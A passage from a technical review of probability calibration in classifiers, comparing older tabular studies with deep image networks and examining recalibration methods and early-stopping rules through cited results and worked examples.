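| Neural networks | close to the diagonal | slight harm |
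| Bagged trees | close to the diagonal | no benefit |
| Logistic regression | close to the diagonal | little benefit |
| Random forests | S-shaped on five problems | benefit with enough data |
| Boosted trees, boosted stumps, SVMs | S-shaped | large benefit |
| Naive Bayes | inverted S | large benefit |

Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks had the lowest losses before recalibration, and boosted trees, random forests and SVMs had the lowest afterwards. Both losses include refinement error as well as calibration error, so these rankings don't measure calibration alone. For example, random forests were in the leading group from the start despite their distorted diagrams, while logistic regression was well calibrated but not in that group. Boosted trees overtook the networks because they were better at telling the classes apart, and recalibration removed most of the calibration error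 that had kept their losses high.

Recalibration made the networks worse partly because of the form of Platt scaling used in the study. Platt scaling applied to the logit can leave a calibrated network unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana fitted the sigmoid to the output f(x) instead, replacing it with σ(a·f(x) + b). No choice of a and b makes that curve a straight line, so it distorts even calibrated outputs. For a perfectly calibrated predictor with evenly spread outputs, the best fit has a of about 5.2 and b of about −2.6, which changes an output of 0.99 to 0.93 and one of 0.01 to 0.07. Predictions from the study's networks also moved away from 0 and 1 after Platt scaling. The harm from Platt scaling is therefore weak evidence that the networks were calibrated, since this version would also damage a network with small errors.

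Isotonic regression provides better evidence, because it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the outputs. The 2005 study used calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases, with ten trials per problem. With few cases, isotonic regression overfitted and did worse than Platt scaling for all nine methods plotted. From about 1,000 cases, it did at least as well. Yet even the largest calibration sets barely improved the networks' squared error, so the networks had little distortion of this kind to correct.

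### How the authors chose the networks

The learning curves and the diagrams use the same models, which are not typical because the authors chose the model with "the best calibration before or after scaling" for each problem and method. They do not state how many networks they chose from, or whether they compared them on the calibration cases or the test cases. The pool was probably large. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) report testing 2,000 models on each problem, spread over seven methods.

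Choosing the best-calibrated of many networks can hide overconfidence that most of them share. Suppose someone trains 20 networks whose average confidence exceeds their accuracy by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A typical network is overconfident by 0.05, but the best of the 20 will be overconfident by only about 0.005, and its reliability diagram will follow the diagonal. The 2005 diagrams therefore show that a search over settings could find a well-calibrated network on nearly every problem, but not that most of the networks in the search were well calibrated.

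The contrast with other methods is more robust, because boosted trees and SVMs had the same advantage and still produced S-shaped diagrams. But models could be selected on their results "before or after" recalibration, which weakens this comparison too. If a boosted model was selected because it was the best after recalibration, another boosted model may have been better calibrated without it.

Choosing the best-performing model can hide a method's usual distortion. ADULT was the only problem in the paper where boosted trees had no S shape. The best boosted model there had stopped after four rounds of boosting, because further rounds overfitted. According to the paper, the usual S shape appears on ADULT too if boosting continues.

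The same could be true of the networks, but readers can't check because the paper does not report their sizes, their training loss or when training stopped. Large networks that were trained for too long may have been badly overconfident and been rejected during selection. The 2005 result is therefore compatible with the 2017 finding that deep networks were overconfident, even apart from the differences in data and design.

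To compare losses, the authors instead chose the model that performed best on the 1,000 calibration cases and then measured its performance on the test set. This is close to what a careful user would do, so the loss comparison describes a tuned network fairly well, though not a network with arbitrary settings.

### Current networks without recalibration

Two decades later, the best tabular networks are still fairly well calibrated on average, but there are clear exceptions. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on the 30 binary problems in TabArena, a curated collection of tabular data sets. They split each data set into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Seven of the classifiers are neural networks:

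- a plain multilayer perceptron, the design closest to the networks of 2005, and RealMLP, an improved version of it
- TabM, ModernNCA and TabTransformer, which are newer designs that also train separately on each data set
- TabPFN and TabICL, which are foundation models: their developers train them in advance on many data sets, and they then classify new cases by taking a user's labelled cases as part of the input.

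The paper reports average ranks for the untreated classifiers, from 1 (best) to 21. TabICL ranked best on cross-entropy at 2.5, followed by CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, at 3.8, with TabPFN close behind. The order by Brier score was similar. On a binned calibration measure, the base-rate predictor ranked best at 3.2, but TabICL and TabPFN were still among the leaders. These ranks don't measure how large the remaining errors are.

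The plain multilayer perceptron did very badly. Like naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, it tended to have a higher cross-entropy than a predictor that always outputs the base rate. No predictor has a higher refinement error than one that ignores its input, so any cross-entropy above the base-rate predictor's must come from calibration error, apart from sampling noise. With 25% positives, for example, the base-rate predictor has a cross-entropy of 0.56, so a network with a cross-entropy of 0.66 would have a calibration error of at least 0.10.

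The two studies treated their networks very differently, so this result does not overturn the 2005 one. Manokhin and Grønhaug did no tuning and no model-specific preprocessing. They turned categories into arbitrary integers and replaced missing numbers with 0, which makes training harder for a plain network than for a tree. Their finding shows what can happen to a network with default settings, whereas the 2005 study reported results for networks selected by a search.

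*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average ECE for confidence of 0.043 for TabPFN and 0.042 for TabICL across 49 classification data sets, using 15 equal-width bins. Both models were right about 86% of the time. On a test set of 1,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated classifier with that accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 0.03 by chance alone, so the models' true calibration errors may be considerably smaller than the reported ones.

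*TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for such models, found an ECE of about 0.02 for TabICL on one large collection and 0.03 to 0.04 for TabPFN on three collections. But Mitra, another foundation model, had an ECE above 0.19 and a very poor Brier score. Mitra ranks among the stronger models on TabArena, so the way the library ran it may be part of the problem.

### When recalibration helps and when it harms

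Manokhin and Grønhaug also recalibrated every classifier with five methods. Averaged over all classifiers and data sets, the results for four of them were:

| Method | Average change in cross-entropy | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |
| Isotonic regression | slight increase | not stated |

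The fifth method, Pearsonify, made cross-entropy much worse. Venn–Abers fits isotonic regression twice for each new example, once with the example labelled positive and once with it labelled negative, and combines the two results. Beta calibration replaces an output p with σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c). This equals p when a = b = 1 and c = 0, so beta calibration can leave a calibrated classifier unchanged. That may be why it improved more cases than Platt scaling, which the study seems to have applied to probabilities, as the 2005 study did.

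The averages are a poor guide to good networks, because they include naive Bayes and other classifiers with a lot of error to remove. TabICL and CatBoost usually had a lower cross-entropy without recalibration, while TabPFN did slightly better with beta calibration. The authors acknowledge that these comparisons are confounded, because they took the calibration cases out of the training data and so trained each recalibrated classifier on fewer cases. A higher loss after recalibration may therefore reflect the smaller training set. The study also includes no significance tests.

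Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, avoid this confounding by comparing the same trained model before and after recalibration. Their benchmark includes 11 strong networks, among them RealMLP, TabM, ModernNCA and newer versions of TabPFN and TabICL, on the 30 binary TabArena problems. They chose the settings for each network that gave the best validation ROC-AUC, which measures how often a positive case gets a higher output than a negative one. This selection is more useful here than the one in 2005 because stretching or squeezing the outputs does not change ROC-AUC, so selecting by it does not favour calibrated networks.

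Recalibration still had little to correct in these networks. The best methods lowered the Brier score by 0.0025 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.0022 to 0.0072. On binary image problems, Platt scaling on the logits lowered it by an average of 0.034, although that average covers only 13 combinations of network and data set. The tabular gains were fairly consistent, however, so the networks were not perfectly calibrated. Beta calibration and two other smooth methods each beat more than 70% of the alternatives on an average problem, while leaving the network's outputs unchanged beat fewer than half.

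An average reduction of 0.0025 could come from a gap of about 0.05 between output and frequency in every network, or from much larger gaps in a few. The wide interval suggests that a few badly calibrated cases account for much of the reduction. Berta and colleagues pool the 11 networks, so their averages do not show which networks were badly calibrated.

The choice of recalibration method mattered about as much as the decision to recalibrate:

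| Method | Reduction in Brier score | Reduction in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 0.0025 | 0.014 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.0025 | 0.014 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0014 | 0.012 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0015 | −0.029 |

Platt scaling applied to probabilities, as in the 2005 study, improved the Brier score only a fifth as much as Platt scaling applied to logits. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but made cross-entropy worse. If the calibration cases with the lowest outputs are all negative, isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly 0 to every new case in that range, and a single positive case there has an enormous cross-entropy.

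The benchmark also covers two older network designs on 104 other binary problems, where no recalibration method consistently improved on the untreated models. That result pools the networks with six other methods, including boosted trees and random forests. Berta and colleagues note in their V-ECE paper that these predictions come from bagged models, which average several copies trained on different parts of the data. Averaging can change calibration, as it did for random forests in the 2005 study, so these results can't establish how well a single network of that type is calibrated.

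## Deep image classifiers in 2017

Guo and colleagues tested the most accurate network designs of their time, trained as the designers had recommended, and found most of them miscalibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a five-layer network designed in 1998. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and a few of the deep networks were well calibrated.

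### Networks and training recipes

The study covers 19 combinations of network and data set, 15 with images and four with text. The ECE is for confidence, with 15 equal-width bins. Twelve of the results were:

| Data set | Training cases | Network and layers | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | LeNet, 5 | 44.92% | 4.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | ResNet, 110 | 27.83% | 16.53% |
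| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | DenseNet, 40 | 26.45% | 10.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | LeNet, 5 | 15.57% | 3.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | ResNet, 110 | 6.21% | 4.60% |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | ResNet, 152 | 22.31% | 5.48% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 598,388 | ResNet, 152 | 1.98% | 0.44% |
| Birds (200 species) | 5,994 | ResNet, 50 | 22.54% | 9.19% |
| Cars (196 models) | 8,041 | ResNet, 50 | 14.28% | 4.30% |
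| 20 News (articles by topic) | 9,034 | averaging network, 3 | 20.06% | 8.02% |
| Reuters (articles by topic) | 4,388 | averaging network, 3 | 2.97% | 0.85% |
| SST (film reviews, two classes) | 6,920 | TreeLSTM | 11.81% | 6.63% |

Guo and colleagues used the settings from the paper that introduced each image network. For Birds and Cars, they started from networks already trained on ImageNet. For the text networks, they used the designers' default settings.

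Those recipes were designed for accuracy. Huang, Sun and colleagues trained 110-layer ResNets on both CIFAR sets for 500 epochs in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016). They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by 10 after epochs 250 and 375, and reported the test error from the epoch with the lowest validation error. Two of these researchers, Yu Sun and Kilian Weinberger, also worked on the 2017 study, whose published training curve shows learning-rate cuts at the same two epochs.

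Other training recipes were shorter. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets, trained them on CIFAR-10 for 64,000 updates. *Residual Networks of Residual Networks* (2016) gave this as 164 epochs and found that 500 epochs produced better results on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Researchers who wanted high accuracy therefore had good reason to train for a long time.

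### How large the errors were

On CIFAR-100, the LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the ResNet's was far higher than its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the two ECEs were only 1.6 percentage points apart, but this understates the difference between the networks. The ResNet had an error rate of 6.21%, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 6.21 points. Its ECE of 4.60% is about three quarters of that limit. Its accuracy was 93.8%, and if it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 98.4%. The LeNet's ECE of 3.02% is only a fifth of its error rate.

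The difference is clearer in cross-entropy. Temperature scaling lowered it from 0.329 to 0.210 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.469 to 0.459 for the LeNet. The ResNet's calibration error, measured in cross-entropy, was therefore at least about 0.12, and many of its wrong answers must have had confidences close to 1.

Even without recalibration, the ResNet had a lower cross-entropy than the LeNet on both CIFAR sets. It was so much better at telling the classes apart that its probabilities were better overall, despite being worse calibrated.

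SVHN and Reuters are weaker examples of miscalibration, with ECEs of 0.44% and 0.85%. Guo and colleagues say that these networks made very few errors, and that the ratio of ECE to error was comparable to the ratio on other data sets. The ratios for SVHN (0.22) and Reuters (0.29) were indeed close to the 0.25 for the ImageNet ResNet, but they were well below the 110-layer ResNet's 0.59 on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. The Reuters ECE may also be partly noise, since with 2,189 test articles even a perfectly calibrated network of that accuracy would have a measured ECE of several tenths of a percentage point.

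The ImageNet result is also hard to explain by depth alone. The 152-layer ResNet was deeper than any CIFAR network and made about as many errors as the deep CIFAR-100 networks, yet its ECE was a third of the 110-layer ResNet's on CIFAR-100. One possible explanation is that ImageNet has nearly 30 times as many training images, which makes it harder for a network to fit every one. Training length may also matter. Huang and colleagues trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR, but only 50 on SVHN and 90 to 120 on ImageNet. The 2017 results cannot separate these two explanations.

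SST is the only task with two classes, which makes it the closest to the problems of 2005. Its TreeLSTM network processes each sentence along its grammatical structure. With 1,821 test reviews, a calibrated network of this accuracy would have an ECE of at most about 1.7% on average by chance, so 6.63% is clear miscalibration. In a later replication, *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) reported an ECE of 7.37% on the same task and a best temperature of 1.8, which means the network was overconfident. A network can therefore be miscalibrated even with only two classes and a few thousand training cases.

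### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

A LeNet and a ResNet differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also varied four factors one at a time. They present the results as plots without printed values.

| Factor | Network | Effect on test error | Effect on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | fell | rose substantially |
| More filters per layer | ResNet with 14 layers | fell | rose substantially |
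| Batch normalization added | 6-layer convolutional network | fell slightly | rose |
| More weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | fell, then rose | fell, even after error began to rise |

Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of filters in each layer. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The depth and width experiments both used CIFAR-100. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated, and increasing depth or width made the miscalibration worse.

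Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network during training so that their mean and spread stay similar from one batch of cases to the next, which makes very deep networks easier to train. "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reported that networks trained with it were worse calibrated, whether the learning rate was high or low, but that it is difficult to pinpoint how batch normalization affects the final predictions.

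Weight decay keeps a network's weights small by adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of their squares. According to Guo and colleagues, the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as the best networks of earlier years, partly because batch normalization seemed to make it less necessary. In their experiment, too much weight decay hurt accuracy but not calibration, apart from a slight rise in ECE at the highest values. They suggest that such strong weight decay may have interfered with training. Choosing the setting with the fewest errors would therefore have produced a worse calibrated network than accepting a few more errors.

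Guo and colleagues state that they "cannot claim causality", although their conclusion describes "strong effects" of these factors on calibration. Changing one factor at a time shows that the factor matters under the chosen training setup, but not how it affects calibration. For example, a larger network probably fits its training data sooner, so with the same number of epochs it trains for longer after that point. The effect attributed to size could then be partly due to training length. Minderer and colleagues also treat training length as a confounder when they compare networks. They found a weaker link between size and miscalibration in the newer image classifiers they tested.

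### Why confidence kept rising

Guo and colleagues propose a mechanism based on the training loss, cross-entropy. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, its error on them can't fall much further, but training can still lower cross-entropy by raising the probabilities the network gives to the correct classes.

An invented example shows what this does to new cases. Suppose a two-class network gives every case a logit of the same size, positive or negative. It is right about all its training cases and about 90% of new ones. Training then makes the logits larger without changing any prediction:

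| Size of logits | Confidence | Cross-entropy, training cases | Cross-entropy, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 |

The training loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so training keeps pushing them up. On new cases, the loss is lowest when confidence equals the accuracy of 0.90. Beyond that it rises, because the 10% of wrong answers add more and more loss. Accuracy stays at 90% throughout. A network with more capacity more easily reaches the point where it classifies every training case correctly. Weight decay limits the growth of the logits. Raising them from 3 to 6 lowers the training loss by only 0.046, so even a small penalty on large weights can outweigh the gain.

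The study's training curve for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this. The network used stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. At epoch 250, when the learning rate dropped, test error and test cross-entropy both fell sharply. Cross-entropy then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the later training improved the network's accuracy but made its probabilities worse.

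They also mark the epochs with the lowest validation loss and the lowest validation error, and the improvement from 29% to 27% happens between those two epochs. Keeping the version with the lowest validation error, as Huang and colleagues did, therefore selects a network from the end of this period, after its probabilities have deteriorated. Later studies have directly measured calibration at different stopping points.

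Mukhoti and colleagues looked at which test images caused the rise. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 150. After that, average cross-entropy on the test images rose, and so did ECE. But cross-entropy kept falling on the images the network classified correctly, so the whole increase in cross-entropy came from the misclassified ones, as in the invented example. The network was becoming more confident about all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

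They attribute this to growing weights. Cross-entropy loss on the training set reaches zero only if the weights become infinitely large, so training always pushes them to grow. They suggest this may also explain why weight decay improves calibration.

Test error improved during the same period, which the invented example leaves out. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) give a possible reason in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied linear classifiers on training data that such a classifier can separate perfectly. The direction of the weight vector determines which class the classifier predicts, and its length determines how confident the predictions are. They proved that as training continues, the length grows without limit, while the direction extremely slowly approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Continued training can therefore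 improve accuracy long after the training error has reached zero, even while the validation loss increases.

The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. It shows that accuracy and calibration can diverge in this way, but does not establish that this happened in a 110-layer ResNet.

### What temperature scaling repaired

Guo and colleagues compared six recalibration methods, fitted on the validation set. For the 110-layer ResNet, five of them gave these ECEs:

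| Method | Numbers fitted on CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | none | 16.53% | 4.60% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% | 0.83% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% | 0.88% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% | 1.00% |
| Histogram binning | varies | 2.66% | 0.58% |
| Isotonic regression | varies | 4.99% | 0.81% |

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling also lets every logit affect every other one, which requires 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted because there were only 5,000 validation images to fit them on, and it made calibration worse.

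Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 by more than 90%, to 1.26%, which is about what a perfectly calibrated network could get by chance on 10,000 test images. Histogram binning did slightly better on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it raised the classification error from 27.83% to 34.78%, because it can change the predicted class. Temperature scaling also lowered the ECE of the 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%, and the ECE on SST from 6.63% to 1.84%. Reuters was the only data set where temperature scaling did not help.

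Dividing all logits by the same number leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so if doing so calibrates a network, the relative sizes must have been roughly right and the logits too large. The mechanism above would produce this error. In the invented example, a temperature of about 2.7 reduces logits of 6 to 2.2 and restores a confidence of 0.90. Guo and colleagues also report that the best temperature rose throughout training on CIFAR-100, as it would if the logits kept growing.

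Vector scaling can correct each class separately, but the fitted multipliers were nearly the same for every class, and cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 was no lower than with temperature scaling (1.049 against 1.044). The authors conclude that miscalibration in these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

That conclusion is too general. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 19.05% to 4.43%, which is still well above noise. Their network was more accurate than the one from 2017, with a test error of 22.73%, and they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the validation set, so a poorly chosen temperature probably doesn't explain the remaining error. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling worked about as well as in 2017, lowering ECE from 4.41% to 1.09%. Gupta and Ramdas found that confidence ECE can also miss errors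 that cancel between classes.

### Differences from the 2005 study

Guo and colleagues contrast their networks with those of "a decade ago", but the two studies differ in much more than the networks' age.

| | 2005 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | eight two-class problems, tabular data | mostly images, with 10 to 1,000 classes |
| Training cases | 4,000 per problem | 45,000 for CIFAR, 1.3 million for ImageNet |
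| Measure | positive-class diagrams, 10 bins | confidence ECE, 15 bins |
| Choice of network | best calibrated of many | published designs and settings, developed for accuracy |
| Training length | not reported | up to 500 epochs in the source recipes |

The different results can't be due to the measure. Positive-class calibration implies confidence calibration, so the networks in the 2005 diagrams would also have done well on the 2017 measure. The deep networks of 2017 failed this less demanding test. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the SST network was overconfident with only two classes.

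The choice of which networks to show probably matters a great deal. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana showed only their best calibrated networks. If Guo and colleagues had done the same with the networks from their depth, width and weight-decay experiments, they would have picked small networks or ones with strong weight decay, and their diagrams would have looked much closer to those of 2005.

The LeNet is better evidence on whether older designs were better calibrated, because the same researchers tested it on the same data as the ResNet. It had the lower ECE on both CIFAR datasets. But its 44.92% test error on CIFAR-100 may mean that it fitted the training images too poorly to reach the stage at which overconfidence develops in the proposed mechanism. Its good calibration may therefore reflect underfitting, and a small network that fitted its training data perfectly could be as overconfident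 as a deep one.

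## How calibration changes during training

Many networks are better calibrated at some early point in training than at the end. Two researchers who train the same network but save it at different epochs can therefore disagree about its calibration. Early stopping explains only part of the difference between calibrated and overconfident networks, because some networks saved at the epoch with the lowest validation loss still had an ECE above 0.10.

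### Outcomes that stay uncertain

A photograph in CIFAR-10 almost always has one correct label, but a medical image does not determine whether a patient will survive. In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) studied networks on two-class problems where the outcome is uncertain in this way.

To know the true probabilities, they invented a disease. They took UTKFace, a collection of photographs of faces with known ages, and gave each person a risk that depended only on age. They then drew each person's label at random with that probability. The network saw the photographs and labels, but not the ages or risks. There were five versions of the disease:

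| Version | Risk at age z | Age 30 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z/100 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Sigmoid | σ(25(z/100 − 0.29)) | 0.56 | nearly 1 |
| Skewed | z/250 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Centred | 0.35 + z/300 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discrete | five steps from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

When the true risks p are known, one can compute a predictor's squared error against them, which is the average of (f(x) − p)². In real data p is unknown, but the Brier score is a good substitute because its expected value is this error plus the average of p(1 − p), which is the same for every predictor. Across the methods that Liu and colleagues compared on the linear version, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.996 with the error against the true risks, compared with only 0.71 for the ECE.

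Liu and colleagues found that their network's outputs were fairly well calibrated early in training. Later, the network memorized the labels and its outputs collapsed to 0 or 1. This happened because the labels were fixed. When Liu and colleagues drew new labels from the true risks at every epoch, the network stayed well calibrated.

Memorizing the training cases can lower the training loss more than predicting the true risks does. For people whose true risk of an illness is 0.3, a network minimizes its expected cross-entropy on new cases by outputting 0.3, which gives a loss of about 0.61. On the training cases, it can get the loss close to 0 by memorizing which of these people happened to fall ill. Any drop in their training loss below about 0.61 comes from fitting chance.

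### Early stopping and a remedy

Liu and colleagues propose a method called calibrated probability estimation (CaPE), which continues training from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. It alternates between ordinary cross-entropy and a version that replaces each label with the share of positives among training cases with similar outputs. If 60% of the cases with outputs near 0.7 are positive, the target for all of them is 0.6, which pulls the outputs down. CaPE has to start before the network memorizes its labels, because after that all the training cases with outputs near 1 are positive and the targets would no longer correct anything.

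On the linear version of the disease, the squared errors against the true risks were:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | 0.042 |
| Early stopping and temperature scaling | 0.027 |
| Early stopping and Platt scaling | 0.025 |
| Average of five networks | 0.019 |
| CaPE | 0.017 |
| New labels at every epoch | 0.011 |

The early-stopped network was still substantially miscalibrated here. Platt scaling lowered its squared error by 0.017, and recalibration cannot lower squared error by more than the calibration error. The root-mean-square difference between the network's outputs and the observed frequencies must therefore have been at least 0.13 (the square root of 0.017). On the skewed version, neither Platt scaling nor CaPE made much difference.

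The real tasks used microscope slides to predict lung cancer patients' five-year survival, German radar maps to predict whether rainfall would increase or decrease over the next hour, and dashcam video to predict whether a car would crash within two seconds. The ECE is calculated for the positive class, with 15 equal-mass bins.

| Task | Measure | Early stopping | With Platt scaling | CaPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
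| Cancer survival | ECE | 0.123 | 0.103 | 0.095 |
| | Brier score | 0.240 | 0.233 | 0.232 |
| Rainfall | ECE | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.051 |
| | Brier score | 0.206 | 0.195 | 0.184 |
| Collisions | ECE | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| | Brier score | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.081 |

CaPE clearly helped on rainfall, where it also made the network better at telling cases apart. On the other two tasks, it was only slightly better than Platt scaling by Brier score. The cancer network learned little from the slides with any method, since its Brier scores were only a little better than the 0.25 that a constant output of 0.5 would get.

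### What theory says about stopping early

Liu and colleagues proved that memorization happens even in a model as simple as logistic regression when the number of input dimensions is large relative to the number of cases. At first, gradient descent brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, but if the ratio of dimensions to cases exceeds a certain threshold, the predictions eventually collapse to 0 and 1.

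Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that for the same kind of model, with a well-chosen stopping time, the predictions approach the true probabilities as the number of cases grows. If training continues forever and there are at least as many effective dimensions as cases, the expected loss on new data grows without limit and the error in the probabilities does not go away. One of their stopping times is the step at which the training loss falls to the true weights' loss on the same data. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true weights.

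Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, proved a similar guarantee for networks with one hidden layer. These networks can get arbitrarily close to the true probabilities if training stops early enough and there are enough data and hidden units. They did not prove that early stopping is necessary, but they showed that with one input dimension, a classifier that fits every noisy label and does not vary too wildly between training points must have a poor test loss.

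In these noisy settings, long training can damage accuracy as well as calibration. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of problems, a classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many cases to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while one stopped early needs only polynomially many. On photographs with nearly certain labels, accuracy can keep improving while calibration gets worse, as in the 2017 training curve. The best epoch to stop at then depends on whether accuracy or calibration matters more, and on whether the researcher will recalibrate.

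### Measuring both parts of the loss after each epoch

Berta and colleagues followed calibration error and refinement error separately during training in their 2025 study of early stopping. The calibration error is Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g∘f), the drop in expected loss from the best recalibration function g, and the second term is the refinement error. Searching over every possible g would overfit the validation set, so they consider only temperature scaling. After each epoch, they

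- compute the network's cross-entropy on the validation set
- find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the same cases
- take this lower value as the refinement error, and the difference between the two as the calibration error.

This adds little work, because the validation logits are already available and only the temperature has to be fitted. Cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T, so a search that repeatedly halves the range finds the best temperature in about 30 steps. Fitting the temperature and estimating refinement on the same cases makes the estimate slightly too low, but a cross-validated version worked no better.

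The estimate misses any calibration error that temperature scaling can't correct. For the earlier predictor with outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the best temperature is 1, so the estimated calibration error would be 0 instead of the true 0.032.

Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration error reached its minimum first. Refinement error continued to fall for some time, and validation loss was lowest between the two minimums. They trained without weight decay to make the effect more visible, so it would be smaller with standard training.

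An invented example shows why the epoch with the lowest loss is best for neither part:

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation loss | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 9.0% |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 5.2% |
| 150 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 5.1% |

The network's loss is lowest at epoch 50, but the network is better calibrated at epoch 20 and better at telling the classes apart at epoch 100. The loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and it barely changes around epoch 50 because calibration error rises about as fast as refinement error falls. Perfect recalibration would leave only refinement error, so the loss would be 0.16 for the network from epoch 100 and 0.20 for the one from epoch 50.

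*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) also tracks both parts of the loss on CIFAR-10 and recommends using calibration error to detect overfitting.

### Gains from choosing a later epoch

To test their rule, Berta and colleagues trained the 18-layer ResNet and a wider one for 300 epochs on three image data sets, this time with weight decay. They repeated each training run ten times and applied temperature scaling to every selected network. The average cross-entropies on the test sets were:

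| Data set | Network | Lowest validation loss | Fewest validation errors | Lowest refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

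Choosing by refinement error instead of validation loss lowered cross-entropy by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, but hardly at all on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 differences are well outside the 95% confidence intervals, while those on CIFAR-10 are less certain.

Most of this gain came from telling classes apart better, and very little came from better calibration. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about half a percentage point. After temperature scaling, the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.006 or 0.007 under all three rules. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.016 for networks chosen by refinement error and about 0.02 for the others.

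The tabular experiments covered 196 data sets and three methods: XGBoost (boosted trees), a plain multilayer perceptron and RealMLP. On most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, choosing the model by refinement error lowered cross-entropy. Choosing it by accuracy often gave a poor cross-entropy, even after temperature scaling. Results on smaller data sets were too noisy to show which rule was best, since even a data set of 10,000 cases left only 1,600 for validation.

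On average, cross-entropy reached its minimum first, then the Brier score, then the loss after temperature scaling, while accuracy peaked late. The Brier score probably reaches its minimum later than cross-entropy because it penalizes confident mistakes less. Berta and colleagues suggest choosing the epoch with the lowest Brier score as a simpler alternative for researchers who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch.

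### Why the two minimums differ even in logistic regression

Berta and colleagues also analysed a case where they could calculate both errors. The inputs of the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread but opposite means, and the classifier is linear with weight vector w. Two numbers determine its performance. The confidence level s is the length of w relative to the spread of the data. The expertise level a depends only on the direction of w and measures how well that direction separates the classes.

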